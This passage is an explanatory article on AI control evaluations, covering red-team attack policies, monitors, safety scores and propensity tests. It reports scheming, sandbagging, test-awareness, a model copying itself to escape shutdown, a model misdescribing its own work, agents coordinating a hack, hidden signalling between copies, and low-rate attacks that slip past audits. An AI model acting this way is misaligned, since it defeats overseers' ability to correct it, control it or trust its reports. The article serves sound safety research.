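# Control evaluations: what they measure, what can be inferred from them, and how Redwood Research runs them

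## Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a capable model

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent harm if the model were deliberately trying to cause it. These safeguards include software that monitors the model's actions, limits on what it can access, and people who review its work. The method is part of AI control, a branch of AI safety research. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with the two researchers who started the field, Filan (2024) described the aim as making sure that AI systems could not take over the world even if they tried.

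In most safety testing, developers give a new model a range of tasks, look at what it does, and retrain it or hold it back if it does something bad. This works much less well against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. *All Science Papers*, a collection from Apollo Research, which tests models for this behaviour, describes a sufficiently capable schemer as passing evaluations and following instructions whenever someone is monitoring it. A model with no hidden goals would also behave this way when monitored.

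### One record, two explanations

Suppose a developer gives a model a routine clean-up job in the company's code, and the job includes an easy chance to disable a monitoring tool. The model does the clean-up and leaves the tool alone. It may have had no wish to disable the tool, or it may have wanted to, guessed that such an easy opportunity was probably a test, and waited for a better one. The log of its actions is the same in both cases. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that the basic problem with evaluating alignment (here, whether a model is free of scheming) is that the model may be producing whatever behaviour testers observe in order to look aligned.

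How strongly a good test result counts against scheming depends on how often a schemer would get the same result. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and models that aren't scheming always pass the test. If a schemer would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 2%. If a schemer would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test may not help. A hundred passes would be very reassuring if a schemer had an independent 5% chance of failing each time, but a schemer that has worked out how to recognise the tests will pass every time.

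A bad result is far more informative than a good one, so it still makes sense to look for one. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a strategy in which developers search hard, after training and before deployment, for inputs on which the model does something very bad, and withhold the model if the worst behaviour they find is strong evidence of scheming. Redwood expects this to be a useful part of a larger plan, but doubts how much can be concluded if the search finds nothing, because schemers have a reason to hide such behaviour. In *AI Control*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood calls scheming a particularly thorny source of risk because schemers would try to sabotage their developers' efforts to detect it.

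This concern applies only to models capable enough to keep up a pretence of good behaviour. In *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, written while Redwood was still preparing its first paper on control, Shlegeris argued that the only reasonable conservative way to decide which models might be deceiving their developers is to measure how good they would be at it. A model too incompetent to think a deception through, he reasoned, is surely not carrying one out. An untrusted model is one capable enough that nobody can rule out scheming on these grounds, though the label doesn't imply that it is scheming. A trusted model is a weaker one that developers judge unable or very unlikely to scheme, and can therefore use as a check on untrusted models. The 2024 essay gave GPT-4 as an example of a model not capable enough to be plausibly scheming.

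That argument has become harder to make for frontier models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's assessments of new models. In August 2024, Apollo judged OpenAI's GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, and in December 2025 it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, outperforming the human baselines. Apollo's July 2026 summary for GPT-5.6 Sol instead reported no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This is weaker reassurance, because it depends on how good the evidence is that the comparison models are safe.

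### Splitting the risk in two

For a scheming model to do serious harm, two things have to go wrong. The model has to be scheming, and it has to get past the safeguards. In symbols:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the model is scheming) × P(harm, given that it is scheming)

The Redwood essay puts the same thing in terms of two lines of defence. Alignment lowers the chance that the model is scheming, control lowers the chance of harm if it is, and a catastrophe requires failure at both. (The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, which need separate treatment.)

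The chance that a model is scheming is hard to measure for the reasons above, and also because nobody has a collection of advanced models already known to be schemers or known not to be, which developers would need to calibrate a test. The essay says that a future technical advance might let developers settle the question with confidence, but that no such technique existed in 2024.

Experiments can, by contrast, estimate the chance of harm given scheming, because it depends on what a particular model can achieve against a particular set of safeguards. Testers instruct or train the model to attack, run it inside the safeguards, and count how often it gets through. The result is useful even without an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming. Because that probability is at most 1, the overall risk from scheming cannot be higher than the risk if the model is certainly scheming.

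This rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a model is able to do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. To measure capability, an evaluator can ask for the dangerous act outright, coach the model through it and try again after a failure. An evaluator measuring propensity has to avoid asking, because a request changes the behaviour being studied, and has to hope that the model does not notice it is being tested.

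Developers were already testing models for dangerous skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could replicate and adapt on their own, for example. The Redwood essay treats a control evaluation as a more general form of these tests, in which the dangerous skill is subverting the developer's safety measures. An ordinary dangerous-capability test is the special case with no safeguards. As long as models fail the ordinary test, developers have a simple argument for safety, but the test doesn't establish what they should do once models start to pass.

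The essay uses corporate security as an analogy for what to do next. A company that takes security seriously can't be sure that every employee is loyal, so it sets up safeguards that would probably stop a few disloyal employees even if they followed the best strategy open to them. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay according to Redwood Research's *Reading List*, want AI developers to treat their untrusted models the same way.

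In a control evaluation, two teams act this out. The blue team designs the safeguards, and the red team plays the harmful model. The red team looks for strategies a schemer could use to cause an unacceptable outcome, then tries to train the untrusted model to carry them out. A common summary of the results is a safety score, the estimated probability that the safeguards detect the attacking model before it succeeds unnoticed.

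Redwood Research, a nonprofit, introduced the approach in December 2023 with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*. According to Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, the paper used GPT-4 "as a stand-in for a potentially deceptive model" to test ways of detecting hidden backdoors in code. The essay followed in 2024 and recommended that developers make sure their safety measures hold even if their models are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert them. At the time, Shlegeris and Greenblatt knew of no other research that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation.

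A good result in a control evaluation can be trusted only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as a real schemer would be, and if the model doesn't sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability) when the testers ask it to attack. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that if a control evaluation directly estimated less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from scheming models, they would put the real figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might be flawed. For a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming, that makes the overall risk 0.5% to 2%, compared with less than 0.1% if the test result is taken literally.

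Those corrections are large, and they are guesses. But people can work on the remaining problems. A red team can take more time, hire better attackers and try again after a failure. The essay compares the whole job to evaluating security against human attackers, which is laborious but not conceptually mysterious. Shlegeris and Greenblatt still expect that models will eventually become too capable for anyone to evaluate reliably in this way.

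### Propensity testing in 2026

One reply to the argument for control is that propensity tests might get better, and they have. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes tests placed inside Google's real codebases for alignment research. Each test, or "honeypot", was a coding task that gave the model an opportunity to pursue a goal of its own. Google's Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, and they seldom showed signs of recognising a test. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their own situation, or gave them a hidden goal.

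This is better evidence than a test in an obviously artificial setting, and it does count against the possibility that the model would take any chance to misbehave. It is weaker evidence against a patient model, which might pass up a small gain to avoid exposure even if it didn't suspect a honeypot. The prompted results are hard to interpret for another reason: the researchers supplied the motive, so the results partly show what the model can do with one. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 paper on generating honeypots automatically in production codebases, also introduces the conflict of goals, through instructions or planted documentation. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* acknowledges a similar problem with Apollo's own suite of scheming tests, which measures capability and propensity "in a way that is hard to disentangle".

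Models have become better at noticing tests. Apollo reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states, and found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. It is unclear how this affected the audit's conclusions because, as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

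Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that injecting awareness reduced it. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a small experiment with a similar result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one honeypot task. The rate fell to 7% when a single line at the start told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a couple of days' work on cheating, which is not the same as scheming, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 had also looked almost unbelievably honest on a wider set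 of tasks. Peralice at first blamed the few runs marked as cheating on bugs in the grader, because of what the model said about its work, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

However, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that all six models it studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change, but telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its performance, and telling it the wrong purpose made it worse. This may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, since the extra line in that experiment mentioned behaviour and so revealed some of the purpose.

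Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, as they did for the ordinary judgement of these six models. That is reassuring about carelessness, but a success rate averaged over ordinary decisions is weak evidence about rare covert acts. A gap in either direction makes test behaviour an unreliable guide to behaviour in use.

Apollo Research, known largely for its propensity tests, demoted scheming evaluations to its second priority in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), behind research into how scheming arises. It reasoned that evaluations of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. By September it was arguing, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that external evaluators need to see more than the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend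 on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) spells out what a developer would need to establish instead. It narrows scheming to one question, whether models ever attempt to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms, and lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

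1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Subversive reasoning would not escape detection.

Behaviour in tests is direct evidence about only one of these claims, the one about propensity. Assessing the others requires access to training and to the company's internal use of the model. Apollo Research has begun to seek that access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI on all four areas.

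The claims also depend on each other. A developer can say that a model never attempted subversion only if an attempt would have left a trace that someone would have noticed. Otherwise, a clean deployment record has the same weakness as a clean test record. An experimenter can test whether anyone would notice by having a model attempt subversion, which doesn't require knowing the model's goals.

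## What a control evaluation measures

Nobody knows for certain what goals an untrusted model has, so in a control evaluation the testers assign it goals. They measure how well the safeguards hold up when the model pursues those goals, and how much useful work the model still does with the safeguards in place.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The blue team first decides which monitor will read the model's actions, how suspicious a piece of work has to look before a person reviews it, what the model can access, and what happens when a reviewer confirms an attack. The red team then studies these safeguards, usually knowing more about them than a real scheming model would, and proposes strategies for getting past them.

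For each strategy, the red team supplies an attack policy, which is the untrusted model instructed or trained to carry out the attack. The attack policy replaces the untrusted model wherever the deployment would use it. Trusted models, such as a weaker model used as the monitor, stay as they are. *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* proposes defining a model as trusted if its behaviour in the evaluation is representative of its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety. An untrusted model might be far more dangerous in deployment than in a test, so the red team has to supply the dangerous behaviour.

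The attack policy is given a main task, which is legitimate work such as fixing a bug in a web service, and a side task, which is a harmful act such as copying the service's user records to an outside server. It tries to complete the side task unnoticed while working on the main task. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the attack policy. The model received 1,000 pairs of main and side tasks, along with advice on pursuing the side task covertly. The tasks came from ten software environments in LinuxArena, a control setting (a test environment built for this kind of research). The side task succeeded in 25.5% of the runs, without accounting for detection.

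The evaluators also run the model on the main task without instructions to attack. These honest runs show how much work the model gets done under the safeguards, and evaluators also need them to set the threshold for flagging a run as suspicious. In Olmo and colleagues' experiment, each of the five monitors read the complete record of a run and rated its suspiciousness from 0 to 10. A rating of 6 means little without knowing how honest runs score, so the evaluators set the threshold at a level that only a chosen share of honest runs exceeds, called the audit budget. With 100,000 honest runs a week and an audit budget of 5%, a developer would need people to review about 5,000 of them.

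A scorer then records whether each side task succeeded. It needs a source of ground truth that the safeguards lack, because otherwise it might miss the same attacks as the monitor. Neither the safeguards nor the attack policy can use the scorer during a run, because a real deployment has no perfect detector of harm and a real schemer would have no such detector to check whether its attack had worked. The red team can use the scorer before the run, while training the attack policy.

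If the red team has several strategies, the evaluators take the lowest score as the result. Safeguards that score 95% against one strategy, 91% against another and 72% against a third have a safety of 72%. An average would make sense only if a schemer picked its strategy at random. Taking the minimum also prevents a red team from making the safeguards look better by adding weak attacks.

Redwood Research recommends that AI developers run control evaluations on the model they plan to deploy, with the safeguards they plan to use. Most published experiments are practice for this, using a current model that few people suspect of scheming in place of a more dangerous one.

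### The safety score

An attack run can end in three ways. The safeguards detect the attack, or the side task succeeds without anyone noticing, or it fails without anyone noticing. Olmo and colleagues combine these outcomes in a formula that follows earlier papers on control:

safety = P(detected) / [P(detected) + P(undetected and successful)]

One measure is the probability of detecting an attack before one succeeds undetected. The formula leaves out attacks that fail unnoticed because it describes a model that keeps trying. Such a failure has no consequences for the model, which can attack again on a later task.

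The formula follows from adding up the ways in which such a series of attempts can end in detection. Let *d* be the probability that a single attempt ends in detection, *s* the probability that it succeeds undetected, and *f* the probability that it fails undetected, so that *d* + *s* + *f* = 1. The safeguards catch the model on its first attempt with probability *d*. To be caught on the second attempt, it must first fail unnoticed, which gives *fd*. For the third attempt the probability is *f*²*d*, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

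*d* + *fd* + *f*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *f*) = *d* / (*d* + *s*)

Suppose the safeguards detect 60% of attacks, 10% succeed undetected, and 30% fail undetected. If the model keeps attacking until it succeeds or is caught, the first attempt gives a 60% chance of catching it. The second attempt adds 18%, the third 5.4%, and the fourth 1.6%, and the total chance of catching it approaches 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. In the remaining 14% of cases, the model succeeds before anyone catches it.

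On a single attempt, however, the chance of undetected success is only 10%. A safety score of 86% therefore doesn't mean that 14% of attacks get through, and the difference can be much larger than it is here. The score would still be 86% if the safeguards detected 6% of attacks, 1% succeeded undetected and 93% failed undetected. The model would then need about 14 attempts on average to either get caught or succeed undetected. If it got only three attempts, its chance of an undetected success would be about 3%. The score is the better guide for a deployment with millions of tasks and many opportunities to attack, but it overstates the danger of a short deployment with few opportunities.

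The derivation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the odds are the same each time. In real deployments, the odds vary with the kind of work. Suppose the figures of 60%, 10% and 30% are averages over two equally common kinds of work. On the first kind, the safeguards detect 90% of attacks and none succeed undetected. On the second, they detect 30% and 20% succeed undetected. The pooled score is 86%, but the score against a model that attacks only on the second kind is 60%. In LinuxArena, with a 5% audit budget, Olmo and colleagues found that the score varied between categories of side task with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A red team that can tell where the safeguards are weak should therefore propose attacking only there as a separate strategy, so that its score counts towards the minimum.

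The score also assumes that auditors recognise every attack the monitor flags, because an attack counts as detected once it is flagged for audit. Suppose auditors miss a fifth of the flagged attacks, and half of those they miss succeed. In the original example, detections fall from 60% to 48%, undetected successes rise from 10% to 16%, and the score drops from 86% to 75%. The formula also counts every detection in the protocol's favour, even if the side task had already succeeded. This is reasonable for a code change awaiting approval, since the auditor can still reject it, but too generous for data that has already leaked.

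### Why one detection ends the count

A single detection is scored as a win for the developer and ends the series. Redwood Research wants safeguards to ensure that a scheming model won't cause a catastrophe before the developer catches it, and recommends counting it as a success when the developer catches a model in the act. The developer then has clear evidence of serious misalignment and is much more likely to stop using the model until there is a credible fix.

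Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this a "catch-then-shut-down plan", but also considers developers who can't or won't stop. These developers could still use the attempts they caught to prevent later ones, for example by training on them. Redwood calls this few-shot catastrophe prevention, because the developer would have only a few examples.

The safety score depends partly on whether developers would act on the first detection, a management decision that the experiment doesn't test. If a company dismisses the first two detections as glitches and acts only after the third, then three detections have to come before the first undetected success. With the same odds as before, the chance of that is (6/7)³, or about 63% instead of 86%. If the company acts only after 30 detections, the chance is about 1%.

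### Usefulness and the value of deploying the model

A developer can get a perfect safety score by never using the untrusted model, so evaluators report usefulness alongside safety. They commonly set 0% at the performance of the trusted model working alone, and 100% at the performance of the untrusted model working honestly without safeguards. The usefulness score is then the share of the untrusted model's advantage that remains under the safeguards. If the trusted model completes 40% of the main tasks, the untrusted model completes 70%, and the untrusted model under safeguards completes 64%, then usefulness is (64 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 80%.

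To decide whether to deploy, the developer has to put the two measurements on one scale. The natural way is to estimate the value of deployment if the model isn't scheming and its value if it is, then weight each by how likely it is:

expected value = P(not scheming) × value if not scheming + P(scheming) × value if scheming

The honest runs help estimate the value if the model isn't scheming, and the attack runs help estimate the value if it is, which the red team tries to minimize. The weights on these two values come from outside the evaluation, and a developer who sets them has to be careful not to count the same evidence twice.

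Redwood's own illustration of the method has a developer who is 80% confident that its model isn't catastrophically misaligned, leaving a 20% chance that it is. Suppose this developer is choosing between two sets of safeguards. It values the honest model's work at 1 point for each percentage point of usefulness, an undetected success by a scheming model at −1,000, and a caught schemer at 0. (These values, and the scores in the table, are invented.)

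| | Lighter safeguards | Stricter safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 80% | 60% |
| Safety score | 86% | 95% |
| Value if not scheming | 80 | 60 |
| Value if scheming | −143 | −50 |
| Expected value at a 20% chance of scheming | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| Expected value at a 5% chance of scheming | 68.9 | 54.5 |

If the developer puts the chance of scheming at 20%, the stricter safeguards are slightly better, and at 5% the lighter ones are much better. This estimate changes the decision but neither measurement, so people who disagree about how likely scheming is can still use the same evaluation.

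### The objection that usefulness assumes an honest model

Some critics say that the usefulness figure makes the method look better than it is. The figure measures how much work a developer can get from an aligned model, whereas control is supposed to provide useful work even if the model is misaligned. In most experiments the safeguards succeed by catching the attacker, after which a misaligned model may do no more work.

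Redwood's researchers reply that this depends on the kind of harm. The experiments described so far concern a rare, severe act that is unrelated to the quality of the model's work on the main task. In one of Redwood's test settings, for example, the model has to solve command-line tasks and the harm is installing malware. Such an attacker has no reason to do the command-line work badly. It behaves like the honest model on nearly every task and attacks on a few, so the honest model's performance is a fair estimate of the work the developer would get from either. Redwood accepts that this wouldn't hold for a model that sabotaged the work itself, a little at a time. To study that problem, it measures how much useful work it can get from a model that is trying to do the job badly.

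The reply works until the first detection. One critic pointed out that a company that had caught its model trying to escape could then expect months of disruption. It would have to retrain the model, bring back external auditors who had missed the problem, and add restrictions that made the model less useful. It might then catch the retrained model trying to escape too.

This is a fair criticism of applying the usefulness figure to a schemer, but the calculation can account for it by subtracting points when a schemer is caught. If each catch subtracts 50 points in the example above, the expected values at a 20% chance of scheming fall from 35.4 to 26.9 for the lighter safeguards and from 38.0 to 28.5 for the stricter ones. The drops are similar because both sets of safeguards would probably catch a schemer. The loss from a catch therefore matters more for deciding whether to deploy the model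 at all than for choosing between safeguards.

### An estimate that starts with "if"

A safety score describes a model together with a particular monitor, audit budget and set of tasks, and it can change if any of these changes. It is not evidence about whether the model is scheming, because the red team supplied the harmful goal. Ideally, a loyal model and a scheming model of equal ability would produce the same score.

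*Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* describes a control evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on the probability of unacceptable outcomes, given that the model is scheming. With a score of 86% and a 20% chance of scheming, multiplying the two risks gives 0.2 × 0.14, or about 3%. This is not a prediction of harm, because it assumes that a scheming model will attack as well as the red team's best strategy and will keep going until it succeeds or someone catches it. A real schemer might attack clumsily or never find a suitable opening.

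The reliability of the bound depends on the red team. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* explains that control researchers make pessimistic assumptions about a model's intentions, but try to measure how good it is at harmful acts rather than assume it is arbitrarily good at them. If they underestimate this ability, the true risk can exceed the supposed upper bound, which is one reason Shlegeris and Greenblatt would correct a low measured risk so sharply upwards.

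The same measurement can cover more than scheming. A model might also cause harm because an outsider has poisoned its training data, because a user has prompted it to break its rules (a jailbreak), or because it misbehaves so rarely that ordinary testing missed it. *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* argues that control evaluations should cover all of these. It points out that existing evaluations already come close, since a red team that can train and prompt the model however it likes treats it as if it were scheming, poisoned and jailbroken at once. This can be too pessimistic about any one of these threats. But a red team that modelled only schemers might be too optimistic about poisoning, because the poisoner could also have taught the model a better attack than it would have found itself.

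### Tests of what a model tends to do

Propensity evaluations leave out the instruction to attack, so their results have to be interpreted very differently. The AI company Reflection draws this distinction about its own tests in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection had an automated auditor put Beam through 16 scenarios, 20 times each. In every scenario, Beam had a job to do and came across an opportunity to weaken some control over itself, such as by disabling a scheduled shutdown or the logging of its own actions. The job didn't require Beam to take the opportunity.

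Beam never committed a clear violation in the scenarios about resisting shutdown or subverting oversight. It did commit clear violations in about 30% of the audits about unauthorised persistence, and all of these violations occurred in a single scenario. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job, and began copying itself to an external workspace so that a copy could complete the work. It usually acknowledged beforehand that it wasn't allowed to do this.

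Reflection writes that these audits "measure propensity rather than capability". They show how often the model takes an opportunity in a constructed scenario, but don't establish that it could succeed against live controls or that it would try in deployment. Reflection also warns against inferring too much from low rates. Several other models scored zero on the copying scenario because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, and so never considered making a copy. A more attentive model with the same inclinations might make one. In a control evaluation, the red team would tell the model about the shutdown and ask it to make the copy.

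In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a propensity test that aims to forecast real behaviour. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools, and the researchers used the rates to predict how often each would occur after release.

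The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Some predictions were much further off. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories for that model, their predictions were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

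OpenAI could identify these misses by comparing each prediction with what happened after release. A control evaluation can't be checked this way, because it estimates what would happen if the model attacked, and the developer hopes that never happens in ordinary use. However, a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to reveal a model that attacks very rarely. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misaligned behaviour at about 3 in 100,000, so a schemer that waited for one good opening in a million conversations would probably not show up. A control evaluation can give the model that opening on every run.

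### When the model knows that it is a test

If the model recognised the simulation, it might behave better because it was being watched, which would make Williams and colleagues' forecast inaccurate. They found that it voiced suspicions of being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Reflection discarded audits in which the judge thought Beam had recognised the test.

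The designers of a control evaluation don't need to hide from the model that it is being tested. The attack policy's instructions state the harmful side task, which already reveals the test. Olmo and colleagues note that the evaluation measures capability, so its accuracy doesn't depend on fooling the model. For example, an evaluation might test whether the model can copy records without setting off an alarm, and knowing that the records are fake doesn't help it do so.

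Olmo and colleagues also built a simulated version of the evaluation, in which a language model made up the responses of the attack policy's tools and nothing actually ran. They used these simulated runs to predict the results of real ones. Adding a self-critique step made the simulated runs harder to tell from real ones but made the measurements of attacks and safeguards less accurate. Accuracy depended on whether the simulator got details such as permissions right, because these determine whether an attack works and what traces it leaves.

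A model that recognizes the test could still underperform on purpose. The request to attack is enough to reveal the test, so disguising the test wouldn't solve this. The red team has to find another way to make sure the model is trying.

The honest runs are easier to distort because nobody tells the model how to behave in them beyond the main task, so they partly measure its habits. If the model works more tidily when it suspects a test, the evaluators will set the alarm threshold too low, and in deployment the monitor will flag more honest work than the audit budget allows. Human reviewers can also distort the result. If they know that a batch contains planted attacks, they may read it more carefully than usual, which would raise the safety score above what they would achieve on the job. Evaluators therefore have more reason to hide the test from the reviewers than from the model.

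## What is assumed about the model's knowledge and planning

Evaluators in effect assume that a scheming model would know as much and plan as well as the red team. They deliberately let the red team study the safeguards and the kinds of task in advance and spend weeks on a plan. A real schemer might have to work out its plan in the middle of a task, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read.

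Buck Shlegeris set out these assumptions in a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. "Conservative" here means erring towards caution.

| Assumption about a scheming model | What a model that falls short might do |
|---|---|
| It is always trying to subvert the safeguards | Pass up good opportunities |
| It is very good at strategy, and none of its strategising is visible | Choose a poor plan, or give away a good one in its written reasoning |
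| All its copies follow one coordinated strategy | Let one copy's clumsy attack expose the others |
| It knows exactly which safeguards are in use | Attack where the safeguards are strongest |
| It knows a lot about the inputs it will receive | Wait for an opening that never comes |
| It is perfect at finding common signals with its copies | Miss a signal, or choose one that people notice |
| It can act at an exact, very low rate, such as 0.01% | Attack so often that testers catch it, or never attack |

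The common signals are Schelling points, choices that people converge on without communicating, as when two strangers trying to meet both go to the main station at noon. They matter when a developer uses one copy of an untrusted model to check another, because to let attacks through, the copies would need a signal that both recognise and people don't.

Each of these shortfalls makes the model less dangerous than the attack policy, so the evaluation overstates the risk if an assumption is false. In *Games for AI Control*, Griffin, Thomson and colleagues formalize this by treating the evaluation as a game in which the blue side commits to its safeguards and the red side then picks the strategy that is worst for safety. A real schemer's strategy can't push safety below that worst case, even if the schemer arrives at it through ignorance or confusion. For this result, Griffin and colleagues assume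 only that the model behaves as though it knows the safeguards, not that it actually knows them.

In practice this guarantee is weaker, for two reasons. First, a real red team tries only a handful of strategies, and an erratic model could stumble on one that the red team dismissed. Second, the safety score can overstate safety, because it counts a detected attack as a success for the defense even if the damage is already done. A red team trying to avoid detection has no reason to propose such an easily detected attack, but a reckless model might carry one out.

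### How close current models come

The assumption that the model's intent is constant may well be false. *Extending control evaluations to non scheming threats* raises the possibility that models will show scheming-like behaviour only inconsistently. The resulting error is smaller than one might expect, though, because the safety score ignores tasks on which the model doesn't attack. If the deployment lasts long enough, a model that attacks on a random twentieth of its opportunities would get the same score as one that attacks on all of them, but it would take about 20 times as long to succeed or get caught.

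Copies of a model have already coordinated outside the laboratory. In August 2026, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR staff members reported that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents could write to each other, but the conservative assumption is that even copies with no way to communicate share a strategy.

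*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested a case between the two. Copies of a model took a quiz, each with only some of the answers in its private notes. They shared a wiki, but a copy could open a page only by entering its exact title, so two copies could communicate there only if they independently chose the same title. The prompt forbade sharing answers. Averaged over five models, copies used each other's answers in 17% of possible cases when there were two copies and 56% when there were 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models.

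In a harder test, *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could pass a hidden signal to an isolated copy of itself in 92% of cases without a casual reader noticing. The next best of the seven models managed 64%, and the other five between 5% and 39%. Guessing would have given 25%. The reader was a small model that wasn't looking for hidden signals, so the figures don't show how well the signals would get past a real monitor. Still, assuming perfect signalling overestimates most of these models, but may be close to right for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

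A result can change completely depending on how low an attack rate we assume the model can hold. Suppose a developer checks a model's first 1,000 actions perfectly and then lets it take 100,000 more without any checks. If the model can't hold its rate below 1%, its chance of getting through the checks is at best about 1 in 23,000. If it can hold its rate at 0.1%, the chance is 37%, and at 0.01% it is 90%, after which the model would attack about ten times in deployment. A far lower rate wouldn't help the model, because at one attack per 10 million actions there is a 99% chance that it never attacks at all.

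*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) tested whether models can take an action at a low target rate, using harmless stand-ins such as putting an unusual word in a business email. With a small hint, GPT-5 stayed close to its target rate down to 0.01%. Two small Qwen models took the action 30% to 60% of the time regardless of the target. When the models had to work out the best rate themselves, none could do it without help. The models that succeeded also had to reason in writing, where a monitor could see it. On the evidence so far, the assumption that a model can do all this out of a monitor's sight is too pessimistic.

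### Making the plan and carrying it out

Evaluators measure the model's skill at producing harmful actions that work, instead of making a cautious assumption about it as they do elsewhere. They take the measured success rate as the risk.

In Redwood's original experiment, the attack policy sometimes wrote a backdoor that got past every safeguard. The researchers counted how often this happened. The most cautious evaluator could instead have put safety at zero, because the model could produce a catastrophic output.

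The rules for the red team follow from this. While preparing the attack policy, it may study the kinds of input the model will get, repeatedly test ideas against the trusted monitor, and use game theory to calculate how often to attack, but it may not see the specific inputs used in the evaluation. Suppose the red team decides which kinds of programming task to attack and what sort of flaw to insert. The attack policy then receives 100 such tasks that neither it nor the red team has seen, and must write the flawed code itself. If 12 of its flaws go undetected, the estimated risk per attack is 12%, even if the red team could have written a successful flaw for every task with a day to spend on each.

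Evaluators assume the model can plan well and test how well it executes the plan, because planning requires less hidden reasoning. A plan can be short, and the model can use the same one on every task. Shlegeris thinks that a very intelligent person who knows mathematics and game theory can often take less than an hour to find a near-optimal strategy against the safeguards he expects developers to use. A model might do that much reasoning unobserved, so he assumes it already has such a strategy. Executing the strategy takes new work on every task, and evaluators can test that work hundreds of times.

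The measured rate is an upper bound on the risk only if the red team plans at least as well as the model would and the model shows its full skill in the test. Both assumptions are plausible for a model of roughly human ability, particularly if it has had little chance to think about attacks in private. They become less plausible if copies of the model can pass hidden notes to each other for months, because the red team's weeks of preparation may no longer give it an advantage.

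Neither condition holds for a strongly superintelligent model. It could find kinds of attack that nobody on the red team would think of, and people can't write training examples of attacks they can't conceive of. The evaluation would then measure the success rate of a human plan, while the model's own plan might work nearly every time.

Shlegeris accepts this limit, but thinks models that are very dangerous, extremely useful and still controllable will come first. A stricter rule would be not to build or deploy any very capable model that is plausibly misaligned. He says many people worried about AI risk prefer this rule, but he considers control more achievable in the political situation he expects.

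### Why grant abilities the model may lack

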